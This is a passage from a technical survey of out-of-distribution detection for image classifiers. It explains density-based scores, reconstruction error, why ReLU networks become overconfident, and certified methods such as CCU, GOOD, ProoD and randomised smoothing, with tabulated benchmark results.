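The inputs −2 and 2 have the same ID density, but −2 is almost certainly ID and 2 is probably OOD. Using the true ID density as the score gives an AUROC of about 0.855. The best possible score, which ranks smaller values of x as more likely to be ID, gives about 0.921.

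Li and colleagues then score inputs with the density of N(μ, 1) for different values of μ. The true model has μ = 0, but AUROC approaches its maximum as μ falls towards minus infinity. A model centred on −10 fits the ID data very poorly but still has an AUROC of almost 0.921, because its density decreases with x over nearly all the data.

That example is weaker evidence against density models than it looks. The model centred on −10 does well only because its centre happens to be shifted away from the OOD inputs, which nobody can arrange without knowing where those inputs are. If they came from N(−2, 1) instead, its AUROC would drop to about 0.079, while the true density would still reach 0.855. If half of the OOD inputs came from each side, the true density would be the best possible score.

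Density also depends on how a file stores the image. Suppose a brightness value x is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, so its density is 1 throughout. If the file stores y = x² instead, the density of y is 5 at 0.01 and 0.5 at 1, although the images haven't changed. A density score would now rank dark images as more familiar than bright ones. The ratio q(x)/p(x) doesn't have this problem, because the change multiplies both densities by the same factor.

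### Tests of mixtures, flows and diffusion models

In 2025, Li and colleagues tested whether better models of ID data are also better detectors. They started with the Gaussian model behind the Mahalanobis score, fitted to a ResNet-50's ImageNet features. They then moved its covariance step by step towards the identity matrix, which treats all directions alike. With each step, the model fitted the ID data less well, but its AUROC on ImageNet-OOD rose.

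Next, they trained RealNVP flow models of different sizes on photographs of faces and used CIFAR-10 images as OOD inputs. The flows that fitted faces worst detected OOD inputs poorly. But beyond a certain point, AUROC fell as the fit improved.

Another test used the Diffusion Transformer, which generates ImageNet pictures by removing noise step by step. Its training loss measures how well it predicts the noise added to an image. This loss is related to a bound on the image's likelihood, so it can serve as a score. The score detected plants and animals from iNaturalist fairly well but failed badly on textures. The model works on a compressed version of each picture, so this isn't a pure test of keeping the whole input.

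These tests show that a better fit to ID data doesn't guarantee better detection, but some generative methods do well when they compare two densities. Van Amersfoort and colleagues list results for a likelihood-ratio method that separates the main content of an image from its background. Its AUROC was 0.994 for clothing against handwritten digits and 0.930 for CIFAR-10 against house numbers. DUQ scored 0.955 and 0.927 on the same tasks. The ratio is closer in form to q(x)/p(x), but it still depends on the choice of the second density.

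Keeping every detail can even hinder detection. Li and colleagues imagine a dataset with 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. If half of the images are dogs and all breeds within a species are equally common, each dog breed is 100 times rarer than each cat breed. A model that learned these frequencies perfectly would rate dogs as far less familiar than cats, which doesn't help detect other animals. They conclude that a detector should model only the attributes that distinguish ID from OOD inputs, but someone has to choose those attributes.

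### Reconstruction error

As noted earlier, exact collisions in z help an autoencoder detect OOD images. But the autoencoder may also reconstruct OOD images well, in which case the detector misses them. Suppose ID inputs have the form (x₁, 0), with x₁ between −1 and 1, and the autoencoder keeps only x₁ and reconstructs every input as (x₁, 0). The detector flags (1, 5), which has a reconstruction error of 5, but misses (4, 0), which is also OOD but has an error of 0. An autoencoder that kept both values would reconstruct both inputs perfectly, so the detector would miss both.

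Reconstruction error works only if the autoencoder discards something that OOD images have and ID images lack. Liang and colleagues suggest limiting the autoencoder's capacity for this reason. A powerful model trained only on ID images may still reconstruct OOD images well. When Li and colleagues added noise to a collection of texture photographs, the Diffusion Transformer often restored them accurately, although it had never trained on that collection.

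Reconstruction error also usually relies on pixel distance. Liang and colleagues give the example of a CT scan of a heart and a reconstruction that shows the same heart slightly deformed. A doctor might consider the two nearly identical, but the pixel distance can be large enough to cause a false alarm.

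## Can low confidence on unfamiliar inputs be certified?

Several researchers have tried to certify that a classifier's confidence (its maximum softmax probability) stays low throughout a region around or beyond OOD inputs. Ordinary networks can't be certified this way far from their training data, because their confidence there usually rises towards 1.

### Why confidence rises far from the data

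*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves the claim in its title for networks built from linear layers and ReLU, including those with convolutions, residual blocks and pooling. These networks are piecewise affine, meaning that they divide the input space into a finite number of regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant. For example, max(0, x − 1) is 0 for inputs up to 1 and x − 1 for larger inputs.

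Suppose an input moves outwards from the origin in a straight line. The regions are convex, so the line can't return to one it has left. There are finitely many regions, so the line eventually enters one it never leaves. From there on, each logit changes at a constant rate, and the gap between the logit with the highest rate and the others grows without limit. The softmax probability of that class therefore approaches 1.

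The simplest case is a two-class network with a single input and the logits f(x) = (x, −x). For positive x, its confidence is 1/(1 + e^(−2x)), which is about 0.88 at x = 1 and 0.99995 at x = 5. If all the training data lie between −1 and 1, the network's confidence is higher at x = 5 than at any training point.

The theorem requires that no two classes have identical weights within any region. With the logits (x, x, −x), the first two classes tie for positive x, and confidence approaches 0.5 as x grows. Even when the condition holds, the theorem covers almost every direction, but not all. For example, with two inputs and the logits (x₁, −x₁), confidence stays at 0.5 along the x₂ axis.

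Dividing the logits by a temperature, as ODIN does, only moves the overconfident predictions farther from the training data. At a temperature of 1,000, the network in the example reaches a confidence of 0.99995 at x = 5,000 instead of x = 5. A detector could still flag logits of (5,000, −5,000) for being abnormally large, so Hein and colleagues go too far when they conclude that no technique working on the classifier's output can identify such inputs. The theorem concerns what softmax does with the logits, and doesn't imply that the network lacks the information needed to tell familiar inputs from far-away ones.

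It also doesn't apply directly to images, because pixel values have limits. If they run from 0 to 1, multiplying an image by 10 usually pushes some of them above 1. Hein and colleagues tested whether the effect matters anyway by multiplying images of random noise by a growing factor until the network's confidence reached 99.9%. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits and 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10. They then lowered every value above the maximum to the maximum, and at least 98.7% of the images still got a confidence above 95% on each of four networks. With a factor of 8.1, about 88% of the values end up at the maximum, so a typical image was mostly white.

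### Training on noise

One response is to train the network to be uncertain about noise, which Hein and colleagues tried in two ways. The first adds noise images to the training data and penalises confident predictions on them. The second, ACET, searches near each noise image for the most confident prediction it can find and penalises that instead. The figures below are average confidences for networks trained on CIFAR-10, where the minimum is 10%.

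| Images | Ordinary training | Training on noise | ACET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 82.5% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Noise altered to raise confidence | 100.0% | 98.5% | 11.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 76.4% | 76.1% | 76.4% |

Training on noise images brought confidence down to the minimum on similar images, but small changes to those images restored nearly all of it. Low confidence on one image is therefore little evidence of low confidence on images close to it. With ACET, confidence stayed low under the changes Hein and colleagues tried, but a better search might find one that raises it. Neither method made much difference on photographs of unfamiliar objects.

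### Architectures that stay uncertain far away

A radial basis function network avoids rising confidence by design. Its logit for class k is

f_k(x) = Σ α_kl × exp(−γ‖x − x_l‖²),

where x_l is a training example, α_kl is a weight and γ controls how quickly the example's influence fades with distance. Far from every training example, all the logits approach 0, so softmax gives all K classes nearly the same probability. Hein and colleagues prove that every probability is within ε of 1/K once the distance r to the nearest training example satisfies

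r² ≥ (1/γ) × ln[A / ln(1 + Kε)],

where A measures how much the weights differ between classes. With ten classes, γ = 1 and A = 100, every probability lies between 9% and 11% at distances beyond about 2.64. They left a comparable result for neural networks as an open problem.

*Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (Rashid, Hacker et al., 2024) keeps the ReLU network and adds an extra class for OOD inputs. The logit of this class is Σ wᵢzᵢ² + b, where the zᵢ are the features and the weights wᵢ are all positive. The known classes' logits grow at most in proportion to the features, but the extra logit grows with their squares. The paper proves that confidence in a known class can no longer approach 1 far from the training data. For ReLU networks, it also proves, under a condition similar to the one on identical rows, that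 the extra class eventually has the largest logit along almost every line from the origin.

"Eventually" can be a long way off. In the example with logits (x, −x), suppose x is the only feature and the extra logit is 0.1x² − 3. At x = 5 the extra logit is only −0.5, and the first class still has a probability of 0.996. The extra class doesn't overtake the first until x is about 12.4. At x = 20 the extra logit is 37, well above the first class's 20.

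Rashid and colleagues tested the design, which they call PreLoad, on noise images multiplied by 10,000. PreLoad had an FPR95 of 0% for all five training datasets, compared with at least 99.4% for the maximum probability of an ordinary classifier. DDU, which fits Gaussians to the ordinary classifier's features, also had 0% for all five. The features therefore separated these inputs from the training data, and the ordinary classifier's failure came entirely from using maximum probability as the score.

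On more realistic OOD data, the squared features made little difference. PreLoad's average FPR95 over six OOD sets was 6.0% for CIFAR-10 and 25.9% for CIFAR-100, compared with 5.7% and 27.5% for a method that adds an extra class with an ordinary logit. Both methods train on OOD images, which probably accounts for most of their advantage over the ordinary classifier's 51.1% and 77.2%.

Some networks don't need this remedy. Rashid and colleagues note that layer normalisation, which many transformers use, keeps the logits bounded and so prevents confidence from approaching 1 as inputs grow. But bounded logits can still produce high confidence. In a ten-class network, if one class's logit can exceed each of the others by 10, its probability can reach 99.96%.

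### A density model inside the classifier

Meinke and Hein (2019), in *Towards Neural Networks That Provably Know When They Don't Know*, produced the first certificates of low confidence for whole neighbourhoods of OOD inputs. Their method, Certified Certain Uncertainty (CCU), gives class y the probability

p(y | x) = [p(y | x, ID) × p(x | ID) + λ × p(x | OOD) / K] / [p(x | ID) + λ × p(x | OOD)].

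Here p(y | x, ID) is the softmax output of an ordinary network, and p(x | ID) and p(x | OOD) are estimated densities of ID and OOD images. λ is the assumed ratio of OOD to ID inputs, which CCU sets to 1. The result is a weighted average of the network's prediction and a uniform one. The ideal classifier under outlier exposure has the same form, but CCU calculates the weights from explicit densities.

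Each density is a mixture of 100 Gaussians fitted to pixel values rather than features. Training keeps every OOD Gaussian wider than every ID Gaussian. The density of a wider Gaussian falls more slowly with distance, so the OOD density dominates far from all the centres. The prediction there becomes nearly uniform, whatever the network's output.

Suppose that each image is a single value and that both densities are Gaussians centred on 0, with standard deviations of 1 for ID and 2 for OOD. With ten classes, the formula limits confidence as follows, even if the network gives one class a probability of 100%.

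| Distance from the centre | ID density divided by OOD density | Highest possible confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 70% |
| 2 | 0.45 | 38% |
| 4 | 0.005 | 10.4% |

The 70% limit at the centre would be a problem for a real classifier, but the limit rises when there are more values. With ten values instead of one, the density ratio at the centre is 1,024 and the limit is 99.9%.

To certify a ball, Meinke and Hein divide the highest ID density that could occur in it by the lowest OOD density. In the example, every point in a ball of radius 1 around the input 5 lies between 4 and 6 from the centre. Dividing the ID density at 4 by the OOD density at 6 shows that the ratio is at most 0.06 throughout the ball, which limits confidence to 15.1%. The true maximum in the ball is 10.4%, so the bound is valid but somewhat loose.

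They then took 200 images of uniform noise and found the largest ball around each in which CCU's confidence provably stays below 1.1 times the minimum possible, or 11% for ten classes. Within these balls, they searched for images that other detectors would accept. The table gives the share of noise images for which the search found an image that the detector scored as more familiar than the median ID image. "Dropout" measures how much predictions vary when the network randomly switches off some of its units, and "generated outliers" trains the classifier on artificial images near the ID data.

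| Detector | Digits | House numbers | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | AUROC, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum probability | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0.000 |
| ODIN | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0.000 |
| Mahalanobis | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0.000 |
| Five networks combined | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0.000 |
| Outlier exposure | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0.000 |
| Dropout | 99% | 73.5% | 90.5% | 100% | 0.239 |
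| Generated outliers | 43.5% | 0% | 100% | 89.5% | 0.253 |
| ACET | 0% | 3% | 0% | 3.5% | 0.999 |
| CCU | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1.000 |

The comparison favours CCU because Meinke and Hein chose balls in which CCU has a certificate. It is still striking that most of the other detectors could be made to accept inputs close to pure noise. ACET did almost as well as CCU, though without a proof. Liang and colleagues' later search for collisions also failed against CCU.

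CCU had a higher classification error than an ordinary network, at 5.8% compared with 5.6% on CIFAR-10 and 25.9% compared with 23.3% on CIFAR-100. A CCU network trained on CIFAR-10 had an AUROC of 0.942 on unaltered CIFAR-100 images, compared with 0.953 for outlier exposure and 0.873 for the maximum probability. The density model therefore didn't improve on outlier exposure for near OOD images, and CCU's certificates don't cover them.

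### Following intervals through a network

In *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*, Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020) try to certify regions around realistic OOD images in which each pixel value can change independently by up to ε. CCU's certificates are useless for such regions, even around noise. CCU uses a version of the Mahalanobis distance, in which a change in a direction where images vary little can count up to 1,000 times as much as an equal change in the direction where they vary most. A ball large enough to contain every permitted change is therefore too big for CCU to certify. Bitterwolf and colleagues point out that, for noise, the failure comes from the mismatch between the two kinds of region, not from a flaw in CCU's proof.

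They use interval bound propagation, which calculates a lower and an upper limit for every value in the network, one layer at a time. The first intervals run from x − ε to x + ε. For a layer with weights W and constants b, followed by ReLU, the new limits are

upper = ReLU(W⁺ × upper + W⁻ × lower + b),
lower = ReLU(W⁺ × lower + W⁻ × upper + b),

where W⁺ keeps only the positive weights and W⁻ only the negative ones. A positive weight produces its largest contribution from the largest input, and a negative weight from the smallest.

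For example, suppose two pixel values are 0.5 and each may change by up to 0.1. The differences x₁ − x₂ and x₂ − x₁ both lie between −0.2 and 0.2, so after ReLU they lie between 0 and 0.2. If the next layer adds them, interval propagation gives an upper limit of 0.4. The true maximum is 0.2, because the two differences can't both be positive. Interval propagation ignores such dependencies, and the resulting overestimate can grow very large in a deep network.

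Bitterwolf and colleagues therefore train the network to have tight intervals. Their method, GOOD (guaranteed out-of-distribution detection), bounds how far each logit can exceed every other logit within the region, and penalises large differences around OOD training images. If no logit can exceed another by more than 1, confidence among ten classes is at most 1/(1 + 9e⁻¹), or 23%. For a CIFAR-100 photograph of a chimpanzee, the confidence of a GOOD network trained on CIFAR-10 was certified to stay below 22.7% for ε = 0.01, which allows each pixel value to change by up to two brightness steps.

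A certificate like this also rules out the most harmful collisions within its region. If an altered chimpanzee image had the same feature vector as a dog image that the network classifies with 95% confidence, the network would also give it 95% confidence, and the certificate rules that out.

Bitterwolf and colleagues summarise results over many images with a certified AUROC, which they calculate by replacing each OOD image's confidence with the proved upper limit for its region and leaving the ID images' confidences unchanged. They also calculate an AUROC under attack, using the most confident prediction they can find in each region. The true worst-case AUROC lies between these two values. The table shows results for the version of GOOD that applies the penalty to all OOD training images.

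| ID data | ε | OOD images | AUROC, unaltered | AUROC under attack | Certified AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 0.03 | CIFAR-10 | 0.997 | 0.984 | 0.981 |
| Handwritten digits | 0.3 | CIFAR-10 in greyscale | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.994 |
| Handwritten digits | 0.3 | Handwritten letters | 0.990 | 0.538 | 0.033 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.01 | CIFAR-100 | 0.700 | 0.547 | 0.542 |

Training used a large collection of web images and none of these OOD datasets. The certificates were excellent where the OOD images looked nothing like the ID images. For letters, detection was nearly perfect before the images were altered, but the certificates were almost worthless.

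On CIFAR-10, the penalty also lowered the AUROC on unaltered CIFAR-100 images, which was 0.843 for an ordinary network. Some of the OOD training images showed objects from CIFAR-10 classes, and the easiest way to guarantee low confidence around those images was to lower confidence on ID images too. Exempting the hardest 20% of OOD training images from the certified penalty raised the AUROC on unaltered images to 0.856 but lowered the certified AUROC to 0.423.

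GOOD's accuracy was 96.3% on house numbers, 98.7% on digits and 90.1% on CIFAR-10, compared with 95.5%, 99.4% and 90.1% for ordinary networks in the same tests. The equal CIFAR-10 scores understate the accuracy lost by using GOOD, because it needs a fairly shallow network to keep the intervals tight, and an ordinary ResNet-18 reaches about 95%.

### Separating the certificate from the classifier

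*Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free* (Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein, 2021) avoids this loss of accuracy by using two networks. Its method, ProoD, combines a classifier of any design with a small discriminator network that estimates p(ID | x), the probability that an image x is ID. As in CCU, the combined prediction is a weighted average of the classifier's prediction and a uniform one. In ProoD, the classifier's weight is p(ID | x).

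If interval bounds show that the discriminator's p(ID | x) is at most u throughout a region, confidence there is at most u + (1 − u)/K, where K is the number of classes, because the classifier can't give any class a probability above 1. With ten classes and u = 0.2, the limit is 28%, whatever the classifier outputs. Only the discriminator, which has five layers with weights, needs a certificate.

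The discriminator also prevents confidence from rising far from the data. Its last layer has only negative weights, and the features entering that layer can't be negative because they come from a ReLU. Meinke and colleagues prove that if those features grow as an image moves outwards in a given direction, the discriminator's logit falls without limit and p(ID | x) approaches 0. They searched for exceptions in 100 directions and found none.

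They found that GOOD's confidence also stays low far from the training data, but for a different reason. In every distant region they examined, the inputs to its last ReLU layer were all negative, so the logits were constant. This violates the condition on identical rows. Hein and colleagues had thought such a violation could hardly happen in a trained network unless its output was constant anyway. There is no proof that GOOD's logits become constant in every direction.

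The following results are for CIFAR-10 with ε = 0.01. Meinke and colleagues retrained GOOD on the same OOD images as ProoD and used the version that exempts the hardest 20%. "Discriminator only" uses p(ID | x) as the score.

| Method | Accuracy | OOD images | AUROC, unaltered | AUROC under attack | Certified AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier exposure | 94.9% | CIFAR-100 | 0.911 | 0.009 | 0 |
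| GOOD | 87.4% | CIFAR-100 | 0.767 | 0.571 | 0.471 |
| Discriminator only | – | CIFAR-100 | 0.629 | 0.578 | 0.571 |
| ProoD | 95.0% | CIFAR-100 | 0.898 | 0.468 | 0.461 |
| Outlier exposure | 94.9% | House numbers | 0.973 | 0.000 | 0 |
| GOOD | 87.4% | House numbers | 0.908 | 0.768 | 0.434 |
| Discriminator only | – | House numbers | 0.726 | 0.664 | 0.656 |
| ProoD | 95.0% | House numbers | 0.983 | 0.541 | 0.533 |

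ProoD kept the accuracy of outlier exposure and nearly all of its ordinary detection performance, and it limited how much small alterations to an input can reduce that performance. But its certified AUROC is modest. For CIFAR-100, its worst-case AUROC is below the 0.5 that random scores would keep under any alteration.

Better proof techniques would hardly help, because the certified figures are already within about 0.01 of those measured under attack. The discriminator itself is weak, and when Meinke and colleagues tried ten architectures for it, the larger ones did no better.

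Meinke and colleagues also deliberately accept weaker certified limits to improve ordinary detection. After training the discriminator, they add a constant to its logit so that it accepts more images as ID. For CIFAR-10 the constant is 3, which multiplies the discriminator's odds that an image is ID by about 20. This would raise a certified limit of 0.2 on its output to 0.83, and the limit on the combined confidence from 28% to 85%.

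The compromise was less severe on Restricted ImageNet, which contains larger photographs of nine types of animal. ProoD's certified AUROC there was 0.575 for flowers, 0.657 for cars and 0.674 for aircraft, and its accuracy was 97.3%. On CIFAR-100, its accuracy of 77.2% was also close to that of outlier exposure, but its certified AUROC was only 0.173 for CIFAR-10 images and 0.197 for house numbers.

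A hospital has to choose a threshold, and ProoD guarantees nothing useful at the usual one, which accepts 95% of in-distribution images. With the CIFAR-10 network, ProoD accepted 9.1% of unaltered house numbers at that threshold, but the certified limit under attack was 100%. No valid limit could be lower, because the attack got every house number accepted. The discriminator alone had a certified limit of 84.9%, but it accepted 76.9% of unaltered house numbers. Meinke and colleagues acknowledge that none of the methods they tested provides useful guarantees of this kind.

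Their results also show why a certificate is useful. They retested published CIFAR-100 versions of ACET and ATOM, a method that trains on the OOD images that are hardest for the network. An earlier paper had reported nearly perfect AUROCs for both under attack. Both had an AUROC of 0.002 on CIFAR-10 images under a stronger search, even though the alterations were only about a third as large as those the networks had trained against. No search can push ProoD's AUROC below its certified value.

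A certificate for one size of region doesn't necessarily hold for a larger one, but ProoD's bounds weakened slowly as the region grew. When Meinke and colleagues tripled the permitted change to about 0.031, or eight brightness steps, without retraining the CIFAR-10 network, the certified AUROC for CIFAR-100 fell from 0.461 to 0.392.

### Certificates from random noise

Interval bounds become very loose in large networks. Franco, Korth and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion Denoised Smoothing for Certified and Adversarial Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, use randomised smoothing instead, which works with any architecture. It replaces a classifier F with its average prediction over noisy copies of the image,

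G(x) = E[F(x + δ)],

where δ is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. Two nearby images have largely overlapping clouds of noisy copies, so their average predictions can't differ much. Franco and colleagues show that no class probability in G can change by more than √(2/π)/σ times the straight-line distance between two images.

They state their main theorem for inputs where G's confidence, p, is above ½. For every change shorter than σΦ⁻¹(p), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the Gaussian cumulative distribution, confidence is at most

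p + √(2/π) × Φ⁻¹(p).

If p is 0.6, the limit is 80%. Once p reaches about 0.66, the limit exceeds 100% and is uninformative. A detector should give OOD inputs a p well below ½, where the theorem as stated doesn't apply. The step about distance in its proof is more useful because it holds for any p. For example, if σ = 0.25 and the confidence is 15%, no change of length 0.1 or less can raise the confidence above 47%.

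A change of length 0.1, spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, alters each value by only 0.0018, less than half a brightness step. A change of the same length could instead alter a single value by 0.1, which GOOD's and ProoD's regions for CIFAR-10 don't allow. Franco and colleagues describe their certificate as tighter than those based on intervals, but the two kinds of certificate aren't directly comparable because their regions have different shapes.

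The certificate applies to the smoothed classifier, not the original. Nobody can calculate G exactly for a large network, so a detector must estimate it from many noisy copies of each image. This is slow, and the resulting limit holds only with high probability.

Franco and colleagues also built a complete detector, DISTRO, which removes noise from the image with a diffusion model, classifies the result, and combines the prediction with a discriminator like ProoD's. ProoD protects only against alterations to OOD images, whereas DISTRO's denoising step also protects the classification of ID images. Across all their measures of OOD detection, DISTRO improved on earlier approaches by an average of about 13% on CIFAR-10 and 5% on CIFAR-100. We can't tell from these averages how much of the gain was in certified detection.

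### Outside the certified regions

The proofs cover inputs very far from the training data and small regions around particular images. A new kind of stray file may fall outside both. It has ordinary pixel values, so the theorems about distant inputs may not apply to it, and it probably isn't a slightly altered copy of an already certified image. Two photographs of the same chimpanzee, taken a second apart, could easily differ by more than two brightness steps at many pixels, which would put the second outside the region certified around the first.

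A hospital could calculate a new certificate for each file as it arrives. But a low limit on confidence would show only that the network is uncertain about the file and everything near it, which can also be true of an unusual tissue slide. A high limit would be inconclusive. The one-sided certificate of Seleznova and colleagues comes closer to what the hospital wants, but it depends on assumptions about the features.

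A certified AUROC averages proved limits over a sample of images, so like any other benchmark result, it applies only to the sources of those images. GOOD and ProoD had useful certificates on some datasets absent from their training, which is encouraging. Their certificates were much weaker on other datasets, and nobody could have known which ones without having the images.

Near OOD inputs pose a problem that better training can't fully solve. A limit on confidence applies to every image in the region, including any ID images there. With ε = 0.3, the region around a handwritten letter "o" may well contain an image that a person would accept as a zero. If confidence is guaranteed to be low throughout the region, it must also be low on that zero, so a detector that flags the letter will wrongly flag the digit too. A smaller region would avoid this conflict in some cases, but Bitterwolf and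 colleagues note that people can't always tell an "i" or an "l" from a digit, and for those letters no region is small enough.
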